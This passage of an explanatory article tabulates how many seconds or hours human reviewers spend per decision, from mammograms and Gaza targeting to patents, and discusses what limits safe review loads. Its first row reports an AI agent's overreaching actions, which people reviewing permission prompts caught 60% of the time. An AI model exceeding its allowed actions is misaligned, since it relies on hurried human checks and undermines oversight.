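| AI agent's permission prompt, in Yan's experiment | 8 seconds | 2,700 | People blocked 60% of the overreach |
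| Target in Gaza, according to one officer | 20 seconds | 1,080 | Catch rate unknown |
| Mammogram, one reader | 36 seconds | 600 | No significant fall in cancers found over long sessions |
| Drug order, at 400 per eight-hour shift | 72 seconds | 300 | Catch rate unknown |
| Search warrant in Utah | About 3 minutes | 120 | Catch rate unknown |
| Pap slide, with software | 5 minutes | 72 | More misses at 3.7 minutes |
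| Israeli parole request | 6 minutes | 60 | Fewer approvals late in a session |
| Disability case, at 500 a year | 4 hours | 1 or 2 | Reviewers sent back 17% of awards |
| US patent application | 19 hours | About a third of one | Less time led to more, and probably weaker, patents |

The longest review time is about 57,000 times the shortest, so a single daily limit for all these decisions would make no sense. The amount of evidence explains much of the range. A mammogram reader can take in a few images at a glance, while a patent examiner has to search for documents that may not exist. The times also reflect what institutions were willing to pay for. Several rows have no measured catch rate, so they don't show whether the time was enough.

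The number of decisions a person can safely review in a day also depends on how much harm a miss does, whether anyone checks the case later and how common bad items are. Birdsong pointed out in 2012 that vaccination against HPV, the virus behind most cervical cancer, would make abnormal Pap slides rarer, and that reviewers may then miss a larger share of them. If so, a daily slide count that was safe before vaccination could become unsafe, even with the same staff.
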